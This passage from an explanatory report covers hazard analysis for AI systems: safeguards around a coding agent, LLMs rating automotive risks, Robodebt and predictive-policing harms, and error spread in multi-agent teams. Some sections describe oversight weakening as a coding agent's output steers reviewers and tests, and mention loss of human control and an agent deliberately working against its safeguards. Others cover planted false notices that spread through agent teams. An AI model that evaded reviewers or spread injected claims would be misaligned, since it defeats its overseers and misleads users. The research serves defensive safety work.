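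Carlucci and colleagues also find that authority is lopsided, because a named executive may approve temporary use of a model before a full audit but nobody has the matching power to cut back its use. Their own table weakens this point, since it also lets that executive restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up. A narrower but still important gap remains, because no document specifies who would pause a model already in use.

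A command can also come too late even when a team is responsible for giving it. In the STPA, the company's safety and security team can shut down a running copy of the agent. An unsafe control action occurs if the team does this only after the agent has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. If other automated systems have already picked up the output, stopping the agent no longer stops the effect.

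With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways in which a well-designed set of safeguards could weaken through everyday use. They describe four:

- **Safeguards loosen together.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. Safeguards that were supposed to back each other up weaken at the same time.
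- **The model changes overnight.** The company upgrades the agent, but its safeguards still fit the previous version.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** The agent reads existing code before it writes more. Over months, tests and documentation come to reflect its judgement, so a systematic error can end up in the tests that should catch it.
- **The explanation steers the reviewer.** A human reviewer reads the agent's account of its code together with the code, and tends to check whether the two agree. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is then less independent.

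Only the first and third are strictly slow drifts, since an upgrade happens in a day and the reviewer's bias can be there from the start. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

They have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs, because FRAM calls for watching people at work and they had only descriptions of how the work should go. They therefore want developers to track figures that would reveal a drift, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and to give an auditor the sensitive details in confidence. They also had to change FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little and people vary a lot, since it does not hold for an AI agent. Because FRAM assumes that variation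 has no harmful intent behind it, the four patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

### What machine learning adds to the diagram

STPA needed fewer changes. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three systems that learn from data: software that warns Dutch hospital staff of blood infections in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They kept its four steps and put their adaptations into a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), meant for people with no training in system safety.

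The largest change is that the analysis starts with data collection. A conventional STPA of the infection warning would cover the software, the doctor and the baby. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for data collection, model development and clinical use. In the data diagram, teams of people control the dataset. One unsafe control action there is to train the model on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. The software is meant to warn doctors before they suspect an infection, so a model trained this way could do well in tests and be of little use on the ward.

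To draw the diagrams, analysts must also decide who controls whom. A doctor who may ignore the software's alarm goes above the software in the diagram, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, the software constrains the doctor and goes above them.

PHASE also widens the list of losses beyond death and injury to include poor performance and social harms such as loss of privacy. Its unsafe control actions include malfunctions, poor design choices, misuse and failures of communication. A typical cause of communication failures is that model builders have no way to report problems to the people who assembled the data years earlier.

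Developers choose a model's data and design but do not directly control what it learns, which limits the analysis however many diagrams the analyst draws. Rismani and colleagues add that boxes and arrows for command and feedback poorly represent people who decide things together or influence one another informally.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and they list only two that modelled how the system was developed as well as how it operates. They propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data, training and testing, and for the layers inside a neural network. A standard STPA diagram of automatic emergency braking contains sensors, a controller and brakes. Theirs also contains the developer who sets the training goals and builds the simulated traffic, so an omission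 in that traffic shows up as a possible cause of a crash. They judge the extension mainly by the additional control actions it captures, but a larger diagram will always yield more entries, and the comparison doesn't show how many of them point to real dangers.

### Can a language model do the analysis?

Analysts have to write a great deal for large diagrams, so they may want to automate some of it. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second copy of the model sort them into 35 general types. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider.

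The best measurements of such help come from the car industry and from an older kind of analysis. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers start from a malfunction, describe what could happen in a given traffic situation, and rate how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a risk class from A to D, with D the strictest, or into a separate label for cases where ordinary quality management is enough.

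*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases that certified engineers had worked through, all concerning a car that accelerates without a command. It tests nine language models on 1,000 of these cases. The models wrote plausible accounts and nearly always named the right people at risk, but they did badly at assigning the risk class. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones.

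The written accounts were also weak on the chain of events leading to the accident, for which no tested model scored above 0.2 out of 1. Wu and colleagues graded the accounts with another language model, whose marks agreed closely with engineers' marks in a sample of 180 outputs. In one case, the engineers described a car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The tested model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether a driver can brake in time.

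The models assigned wrong risk classes mainly because they misjudged whether someone could avoid the harm. A simple set of rules that used only a few facts about each scene did better on this judgment than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models made one dangerous error more often. They wrongly marked 41.0% of cases in classes A to C as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 14.9%.

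Newer models may do better. The study provides little evidence about hazards between working parts, because each case starts the model from a malfunction. Its results suggest that, for now, a language model can sensibly help draft scenarios for engineers to rate.

### Do these methods find more than failure analysis?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with fault trees, failure mode analysis and similar methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software. In some of these comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA took much less time and money.

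The comparisons with a hidden accident are the most persuasive evidence, since the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. But the claim comes from the people who developed the method, and they give no counts and only cite presentations at their own workshops. The handbook therefore does not show how many more causes the analysts found, or how many of these mattered. Thomas lists 14 applications of the formal scenario procedure and reports that each revealed critical scenarios previously overlooked. Most of them are projects at or with MIT, where he works. A second analysis of a system often finds something new whatever the method, so part of the gain may come from the extra hours.

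A convincing comparison would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, then count the hazards each team found that outside experts or later accidents confirmed. It would also help settle the argument about how much effort the method takes. Rismani and colleagues name time and expertise as limits of the method, and Berger warns that even a narrow system can require an extensive analysis.

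There is still good reason to expect STPA to reveal hazards that failure analysis misses, because an analyst who lists only broken parts has no place to record a late answer from a helper that has not failed. This advantage follows from the structure of the method, but its size is unknown. Berger recommends STPA as a supplement to the usual safety work, which is a safer conclusion than recommending it as a replacement.

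### Disagreement, ranking and completeness

Two analysts who study the same system can produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, because analysts must decide what counts as a loss, who counts as a controller and where the system ends. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to record these judgements so that others can challenge them. Thomas believes that the formal scenarios make results depend less on who does the analysis. Engineers can agree closely on a narrower task. The two who reviewed each SAFARI case gave matching answers about 90% of the time, but they had trained together on the same definitions. They also worked from a fixed scenario and an existing analysis, whereas STPA analysts must first diagram the system themselves.

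Mistakes in setting the boundary of an analysis can do the most damage. Berger suggests leaving restarts and shutdowns out of a first analysis to keep it manageable, or analysing them separately. For a robotaxi fleet, the first option would exclude the hours after the company suspends service, which is when incident reports peaked during the blackout.

The items on these lists are also hard to rank. Leveson and Thomas propose ranking each result by the losses it can lead to, which works if the losses differ clearly. In the analysis of the coding agent, seven of the eight hazards can lead to the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure, so this ranking barely separates them. Berger uses risk priority numbers, a scoring system from failure mode analysis in which engineers usually multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. But there may be no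 basis for estimating the frequency of interactions that have never occurred. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings and leave the task to people inside a company who can see its incident records.

Nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. Thomas hopes that the method's formal structure will one day allow mathematical proofs of coverage, which is reasonable for a single control loop. If a command leads to harm, the problem must lie in the decision, the feedback, the path of the command or the response. A command can be unsafe in four ways, so the analyst has 16 combinations to examine. But a proof would cover only the diagram, so it would miss any controller left out of it.

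An empty box is also ambiguous. Carlucci and colleagues list no command by the agent or its overseers that could be unsafe because it lasted too long or ended too soon. There may be no such command, or, as with the helper's confirmation, finding one may depend on someone first noticing that a permission can outlast the situation it was meant for.

An analyst working through the boxes in the structure before the ferry jam in Washington would have had to ask why a driver who gets the signal to leave the ferry might not drive off. But someone in the room would have had to know about the rental company's new anti-theft device to answer that the car had disabled itself during the crossing.

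## How does one automated decision grow into a wider ethical harm?

Nearly everyone would count the injuries, late ambulances and blocked streets in the robotaxi examples as losses. Automated decisions can also treat people unfairly, expose private information, deceive people, or leave them with no way to challenge a mistake. The steps of STPA still apply, but the first is harder because people disagree about what counts as a loss and how serious it is.

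### Whose loss counts

People harmed by an automated decision can be harder to identify than the passengers in a crashed car. Someone rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) adopts an older definition of a stakeholder as anyone with something at risk in a system. It also describes how a stakeholder's power to influence the outcome, the legitimacy of their claim, and its urgency affect how much attention they get. A welfare recipient can have an urgent and legitimate claim but almost no power, so analysts who consult only the people who can delay a project will miss that person's losses.

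Someone then has to judge how severe the harm is. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. When the interviewees tried failure mode analysis on their own systems, they asked whether to score harm to the company, to users or to society. One ethicist worried about "imposing an American lens" on the analysis. Interviewees knew they needed outside expertise, but finding and briefing the right people takes time, and companies reward product teams for launching products.

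A harm can also go unnoticed because it is spread across many people. If a billing program wrongly charges 100,000 people $50 each, they lose $5 million in total, but few would hire a lawyer over $50, and each person may assume the charge is an isolated mistake. Rating severity one victim at a time would put this error near the bottom of the scale. It would also miss harms that accumulate on the same people, as when several firms use similar models and all reject the same applicant.

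### From values to requirements

In 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It extends ordinary hazard analysis to ethical harm, meaning damage to psychological, social or environmental well-being. Designers work through a list of ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on the robot. For each hazard, they ask what harm it could cause in their product, choose a way to reduce the risk, and decide how to check that the remedy works. For example, a care robot that appears to have feelings may lead a patient to trust it as a friend. Its designers could make it obvious that the robot is a machine, then test whether patients understand this. The list gives engineers without training in ethics a place to start, but it includes only hazards that someone has already thought of.

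IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, starts from values. Its main steps are:

1. Describe how the system will work and whom it will affect, including people who never use it.
2. Find out what those people value, and consider the system's consequences, its effect on people's character, and the duties it touches. Then rank the values.
3. Turn each important value into a requirement, and the requirement into something engineers can build and test.
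4. Look for ways in which the design could violate these requirements, and change the design to reduce the risk.

For a benefits agency, the value might be fairness, and the requirement could be that nobody should owe money based on a guess. Engineers could then build software that issues a debt only if it holds a payslip or bank record for that period. A company can follow all these steps and still rank the values in its own favour, so the result depends heavily on who takes part in the second step.

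*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the older engineering methods could find social harms without any changes. The researchers applied failure mode analysis and STPA to text-to-image software, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such software. They separately analysed how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with safety filters, and how a film-maker uses the product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and together they identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards.

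One of these hazards begins with a filter that removes non-English text but may also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. A model trained on the remaining text cannot draw what those words describe, so artists from these groups get a worse tool. Both methods identified this chain. STPA also identified a problem in which the team responsible for ethical requirements delivers them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters.

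These results show that the methods can identify plausible social hazards, but not how many are real, because Rismani and colleagues compared their list with published research and news reports and did not observe the harms directly.

A control diagram can also help trace a harm to the people who could have prevented it. In the hospital warning system that Rismani and colleagues analysed for their PHASE guideline, a wrong diagnosis could result from gaps in the data, poor training of the model, a doctor misunderstanding the alarm, or two of these together. An audit of the model alone might find acceptable accuracy and fairness but miss that doctors trust the alarm too much. To see the whole problem, analysts need access to the data, the model and the ward, which they rarely get with commercial AI products.

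### A remark about stress becomes a formal report

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imagined workplace chatbot that offers mental health support. An employee tells the chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service analyses the messages and classifies the case as a mental health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The employee's moment of stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report.

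Each component may have worked as intended. The database found relevant messages, the outside service treated a possible crisis with caution, and the language model followed the plan it received. The employee still lost some privacy and may not know which message led to the report.

Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a component cascade. One component can add information, change how the model behaves, adapt it to a user, block content or alter the format, and the next component works with the result. The term also covers components that weaken or cancel each other's effects.

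Their second concept, the stakeholder cascade, concerns the people and organisations that control the components. Each can usually see only its own part. In the chatbot example, the division might look like this:

| Party | What it can check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Which messages the database adds, what the crisis plan contains | How the outside service reaches its verdict |
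| Outside service | How accurately it classifies the text it receives | What the employer does with the verdict |
| Model developer | How the model answers test questions | The crisis plan and the added messages |
| Employee | The original remark and the final reply | Everything in between |

Auditors face the same limits. Those who test a language model by itself leave out the database and the outside service. Others vary one component and keep the rest fixed, so they miss effects that appear only in combination. Auditors who test the finished chatbot might notice too many formal reports but be unable to find the cause. They might not even see the reports, because the crisis plan starts only after a positive verdict, which neutral test sentences would never produce. Neumann and Singh add that publishing the language model's internals would not solve the problem, since the components around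 it could stay hidden. They want methods that track data as it passes between components, though they acknowledge that revealing safety instructions could help attackers.

Their paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often such chains cause harm. An employer could get a first estimate by sending harmless remarks through the whole chain and counting how many are reported. If the chain escalated 1% of them, and 10,000 employees each made one such remark a week, the company would receive 100 unjustified reports a week.

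### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The chatbot's chain ends with a report, but in a feedback loop the result of one decision becomes data for the next. A well-known example is predictive policing software, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities used in the 2010s to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically what can go wrong.

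In the simplest model, one officer covers two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of all recorded incidents. The officer can record incidents only there that day.

Suppose that the districts have equal crime rates, but that old records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. The next record will come from A with a probability of 0.6, simply because the officer is more likely to be there. A's expected share after that record is:

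(60 + 0.6) ÷ 101 = 0.6

The same reasoning applies to every later record, so on average the split stays at 60/40 however much data the police collect. Chance can still shift the split in any one city. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve for proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, A's final share has a 95% chance of being between about 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4 records, the range is about 30% to 86%, so a few chance events early on can permanently determine where patrols go.

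A small difference in true crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B, a proportional split would send about 48% of patrols to A, but in the model all patrols eventually go to B. Each visit to B produces slightly more records, which attract more visits, and the split does not stabilize until A's share reaches zero.

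This drift can be very slow. If the police keep every record and start with the 60/40 split in favour of A, A's share would take roughly 140,000 records to fall to 43%. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol, the commercial program that Ensign and colleagues studied.

Another simulation ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one district and only 7 in another, although drug use, as estimated from public health data, was just 1.6 times as high in the first. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 61% of them to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, with old records expiring, the model shifted towards sending all patrols there. Including crime reports from residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

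The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers find, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, both districts then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true proportions.

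The correction works if officers and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, reporting varies by area and type of crime. If officers write up minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other, the corrected data will still show a false difference. People in the over-patrolled district may be harmed by many extra stops and a few extra arrests, none of which looks like a software error.

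### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and it harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Programmers wrote the software's rules by hand, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that it was not technically an AI system.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for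 repayment.

An example with invented figures shows the error. A student works full time for 13 fortnights and earns A$26,000. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing, and correctly reports this while receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The software calculates an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to have been entitled to none of it, and she gets a bill for 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing. The tax record is accurate and the division is correct, but an annual total doesn't show when she earned the money. An expert who advised the later public inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

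*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. That averages roughly A$2,000 each, which is a lot for someone on benefits but small for a court case.

The Robodebt software could repeat one error very quickly. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the government automated an existing procedure and removed people from it, aiming to start as many cases in a week as the department usually handled in a year. Staff working by hand could have made the same mistake, but far less often.

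However, officials decided to treat an average as evidence and make recipients disprove it. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services had advised that the planned use of averaging was unlawful. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

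Many people then tried to correct the error. Recipients could send in documents, but Clarke notes in a case study of the scheme that these concerned income from years earlier. Some debts went back to 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond because of disability or distress. Markers on their files should have protected them, but these often lapsed. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

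The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke social security law. According to The New Daily (2023), the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

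Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm that help to explain why this one lasted so long. Recourse stops a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. A recipient who won at a tribunal had recourse against one debt, but the software went on averaging everyone else's income. Repair matched the scale of the harm only when the government cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected. Preventing the harm would have required little more than the rule from the benefits example, that no debt may rest on a guess. More accurate income estimates would have produced fewer false debts, but people without old payslips would still have had to disprove an estimate.

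The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. Because earlier warnings had failed to stop the scheme, it also recommended that markers for vulnerable people no longer expire automatically and that senior officials hear about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions. It asked the government only to consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider both.

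### Can ethical harms have a score?

Many specialists doubt that risk priority numbers, which multiply scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, make sense for ethical harms. An interviewee told Rismani and colleagues that a serious concern might be 10% or 90% likely, and that nobody could tell which. Multiplying the scores also hides a moral choice. A minor harm that happens constantly might score 3 × 10 × 3, and one that occasionally ruins a life might score 10 × 3 × 3. Both come to 90, although few people would consider them equally bad.

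Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds the technical objection that failure mode analysis suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. Robodebt's averaging, for instance, systematically misjudged people with uneven earnings.

Khlaaf still thinks that analysts can rate ethical harms if they first define the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. This hundredfold range is too wide for fine comparisons, but analysts could use such ratings to separate urgent problems from remote ones. The conditions of use are easier to define for a benefits program, which has known rules and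 recipients, than for a general chatbot with countless uses.

For a narrow system, an agency can also measure the likelihood. If it checked 400 randomly chosen debts against payslips and found 100 to be wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 25%, plus or minus four percentage points. A random sample is better than a count of successful appeals, which leaves out everyone who paid without complaining. Severity remains a matter of judgement. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately, then compare their lists.

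Some requirements need no score. An agency that must not issue unlawful debts has to fix a rule that produces them, however many people it affects. The constraints in STPA also apply without a score. Scores help when an agency has several lawful options and cannot fix every problem at once.

Scores and constraints cannot settle whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis could make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that machines should not classify anyone's gender at all.

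## How do errors spread among AI agents that work together?

In the imagined workplace chatbot, a remark about stress became a crisis report as it passed through a fixed chain of components. An error can take many more routes through a team of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry them out. Developers often split a task among several agents with different roles. On a software project, one agent might plan the work, another write the code and a third review it.

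### How a false statement gains support

Agents mostly exchange ordinary text. A planning agent's message, for example, becomes part of what a coding agent's model reads. Agents can also read tool results and a shared memory of notes from earlier steps. Any of these can contain an error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a booking tool that reported a successful flight change without making the change. An agent that relies on this report misinforms the customer, and a second agent might then reserve a hotel for the wrong night. Looking up the reservation again would show the old flight.

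Conventional software can often detect a damaged message because a field is missing or a checksum does not match, but a fluent false sentence passes such checks and enters the next model's input. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that this can magnify small errors.

Repetition can then make the false sentence look well supported. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a second agent reads a claim that the first agent made up and repeats it in its answer. A third agent now finds the claim in two places. Suppose three agents each get a certain kind of question wrong 20% of the time. If they work independently, all three are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time, so their agreement is good evidence. If the second and third copy the first, all three are wrong 20% of the time.

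Voting does not reliably stop errors from spreading among agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material made the decision.

A false claim can also persist after the agents that invented it have left. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which honest agents remember the claim and publish it again. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports the same persistence in teams that had to piece together a fact from scattered evidence. Adding agents with no evidence of their own made these teams less likely to agree on the false answer, but the teams became uncertain instead of settling on the true one. The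 paper recommends recording where each claim came from, so that agents can tell first-hand evidence from repeated messages.

### A threshold for spreading

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent is a point in a network, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes. An agent counts as having adopted an error if its output asserts the error or depends on it, but not if it mentions the error only to reject it.

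The model has two main parameters. β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round from one agent it reads. δ (delta) is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in a round. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, its probability in the next round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that agent i already had the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the error but picked it up. The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying over every agent j that agent i reads, which gives the chance that none of them passes the error on. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

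While the error is rare, the chances of catching it from different agents nearly add up. The expected number of agents with the error then changes each round by a factor that settles near 1 − δ + β × ρ. The error grows at first if this factor exceeds 1, which means:

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ (rho) is the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly its connections multiply a signal. It is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom. Suppose every agent starts with the number 1 and, in each round, replaces its number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. If four agents all read one another, each sum has three terms, so the numbers triple every round and ρ is 3. If three workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, the numbers triple every two rounds, so ρ is √3, or about 1.73.

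An example with invented figures shows both sides of the threshold. Four agents all read one another, one of them starts with an error, and δ is 0.3. If β is 0.2, then β × ρ is 0.6, which is above the threshold. After one round, the first agent still has the error with a probability of 0.7, and each of the others has adopted it with a probability of 0.2. The expected number of agents with the error is 0.7 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.3. If β is only 0.05, then β × ρ is 0.15, and the same sum gives 0.85. Repeating the full equation gives these expected numbers:

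| Round | β = 0.2 (above the threshold) | β = 0.05 (below the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.59 |
| Long run | about 1.8 | 0 |

Growth slows in the first case because fewer agents are left to adopt the error. It levels off when new adoptions balance corrections.

The layout alone can determine whether an error grows or dies out. If β is 0.15 and δ is still 0.3, β × ρ is 0.45 for four agents that all read one another, so the error grows. For a coordinator and three workers, β × ρ is 0.26, so the error dies out.

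Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real agents by having teams of five pass on a meaningless codeword. The curves matched well, but this is a weak test because each fit adjusted two parameters to only four points. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 in every layout. Such low correction is unsurprising, since agents have no reason to reject a codeword. With so little correction, nearly any team in which messages can travel in a circle lies far above the threshold, so the threshold hardly separates safe designs from unsafe ones.

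The shortcut also misses one-way chains. The last agent's output goes to no other agent, so the numbers in the summing exercise eventually all become 0, and ρ is 0. The condition β × ρ > δ can then never hold, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The full equation handles this case. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

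### A planted error in six frameworks

For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They ran the test in six software frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents per team. In five frameworks, every agent ended up with the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did.

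The team's layout affected how fast the error spread. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, it spread to the workers as soon as the coordinator adopted it. In teams where all agents read a shared conversation, it spread within three messages. Agents assigned to review the others' work also adopted the error. A reviewer that compares code with a plan will not catch a mistake that is also in the plan.

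An error's spread also depended on where it began. In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a coordinator, errors that began with the coordinator had an infection rate of 100%, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI for errors that began with a worker.

The result of 100% depends heavily on where the researchers put the notice. They placed it in the first agent's system instructions, which developers train models to follow. When they inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in 5% of runs or fewer for most combinations of framework and task, although in MetaGPT it did so in 46.7% of runs on logic and calculation problems. The tracer experiment therefore shows what happens once a team treats an error as authoritative, but not how often a stray mistake gains that status.

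Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. On average, 1.0 rounds of contaminated work came before a correction at the second message, and 3.9 rounds came before one at the sixth. But because their measure counts work done before the correction, it tends to rise with delay even if the agents accept late corrections as readily as early ones.

### Filtering the messages

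Xie and colleagues propose a filter that sits between the agents and leaves the team's layout unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The filter has three modes for handling claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.

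The researchers tested the filter on plain and disguised false claims in three frameworks. They compared it with a simpler remedy in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. They measured resource use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Method | Final output free of the error | Output usable and free of the error | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
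|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast filter | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced filter | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict filter | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Most of the benefit comes from the fast mode. The strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens to gain another five percentage points of usable output. Blocking is essential. With the checks in place but the blocking step removed, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any filter.

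The fast filter was less effective than average against one kind of disguised claim, keeping only 58.3% of LangGraph's outputs clean. The filter's most thorough check also used a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A company that gives its agents an open-ended task may have nothing comparable.

In two of the teams, the researchers also fitted the spreading model with and without the filter. The fast mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 in one team and from 0.26 to 0.05 in the other. Both teams remained above the threshold because the fitted δ was close to zero. The filter worked by slowing the spread so much that the task ended before most agents had adopted the error. In a team that runs for weeks, the same filter might only postpone the spread.

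### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, drop the assumption that all agents are equally susceptible to errors. In their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a team of agents answers a question twice, once normally and once with an error in its input. A separate language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From many pairs of runs, the researchers estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. They then multiply these estimates along each path through the team and add up the products.

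In an example with invented figures, a researcher agent passes on 0.8 of any change in its input. A writer and a fact-checker both read its report. The writer passes on 0.5 of any change in the report, and the fact-checker passes on 0.25. An editor combines their texts and passes on both changes in full. The change in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.6 of the original change. The actual method tracks four kinds of error at once, including false facts and made-up content, so it can represent an agent that receives one kind and produces another.

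REPA was much better at ranking situations by how strongly they spread errors than a method that related the first input directly to the final output. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for the direct method, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could use REPA to choose the less susceptible of two designs, but not to predict how much damage an error will do.

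The method can also help find a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, a variant of the method identified it 77% of the time. Picking out agents whose output had changed worked only 43% of the time, because the output of agents downstream of the fault changes too.

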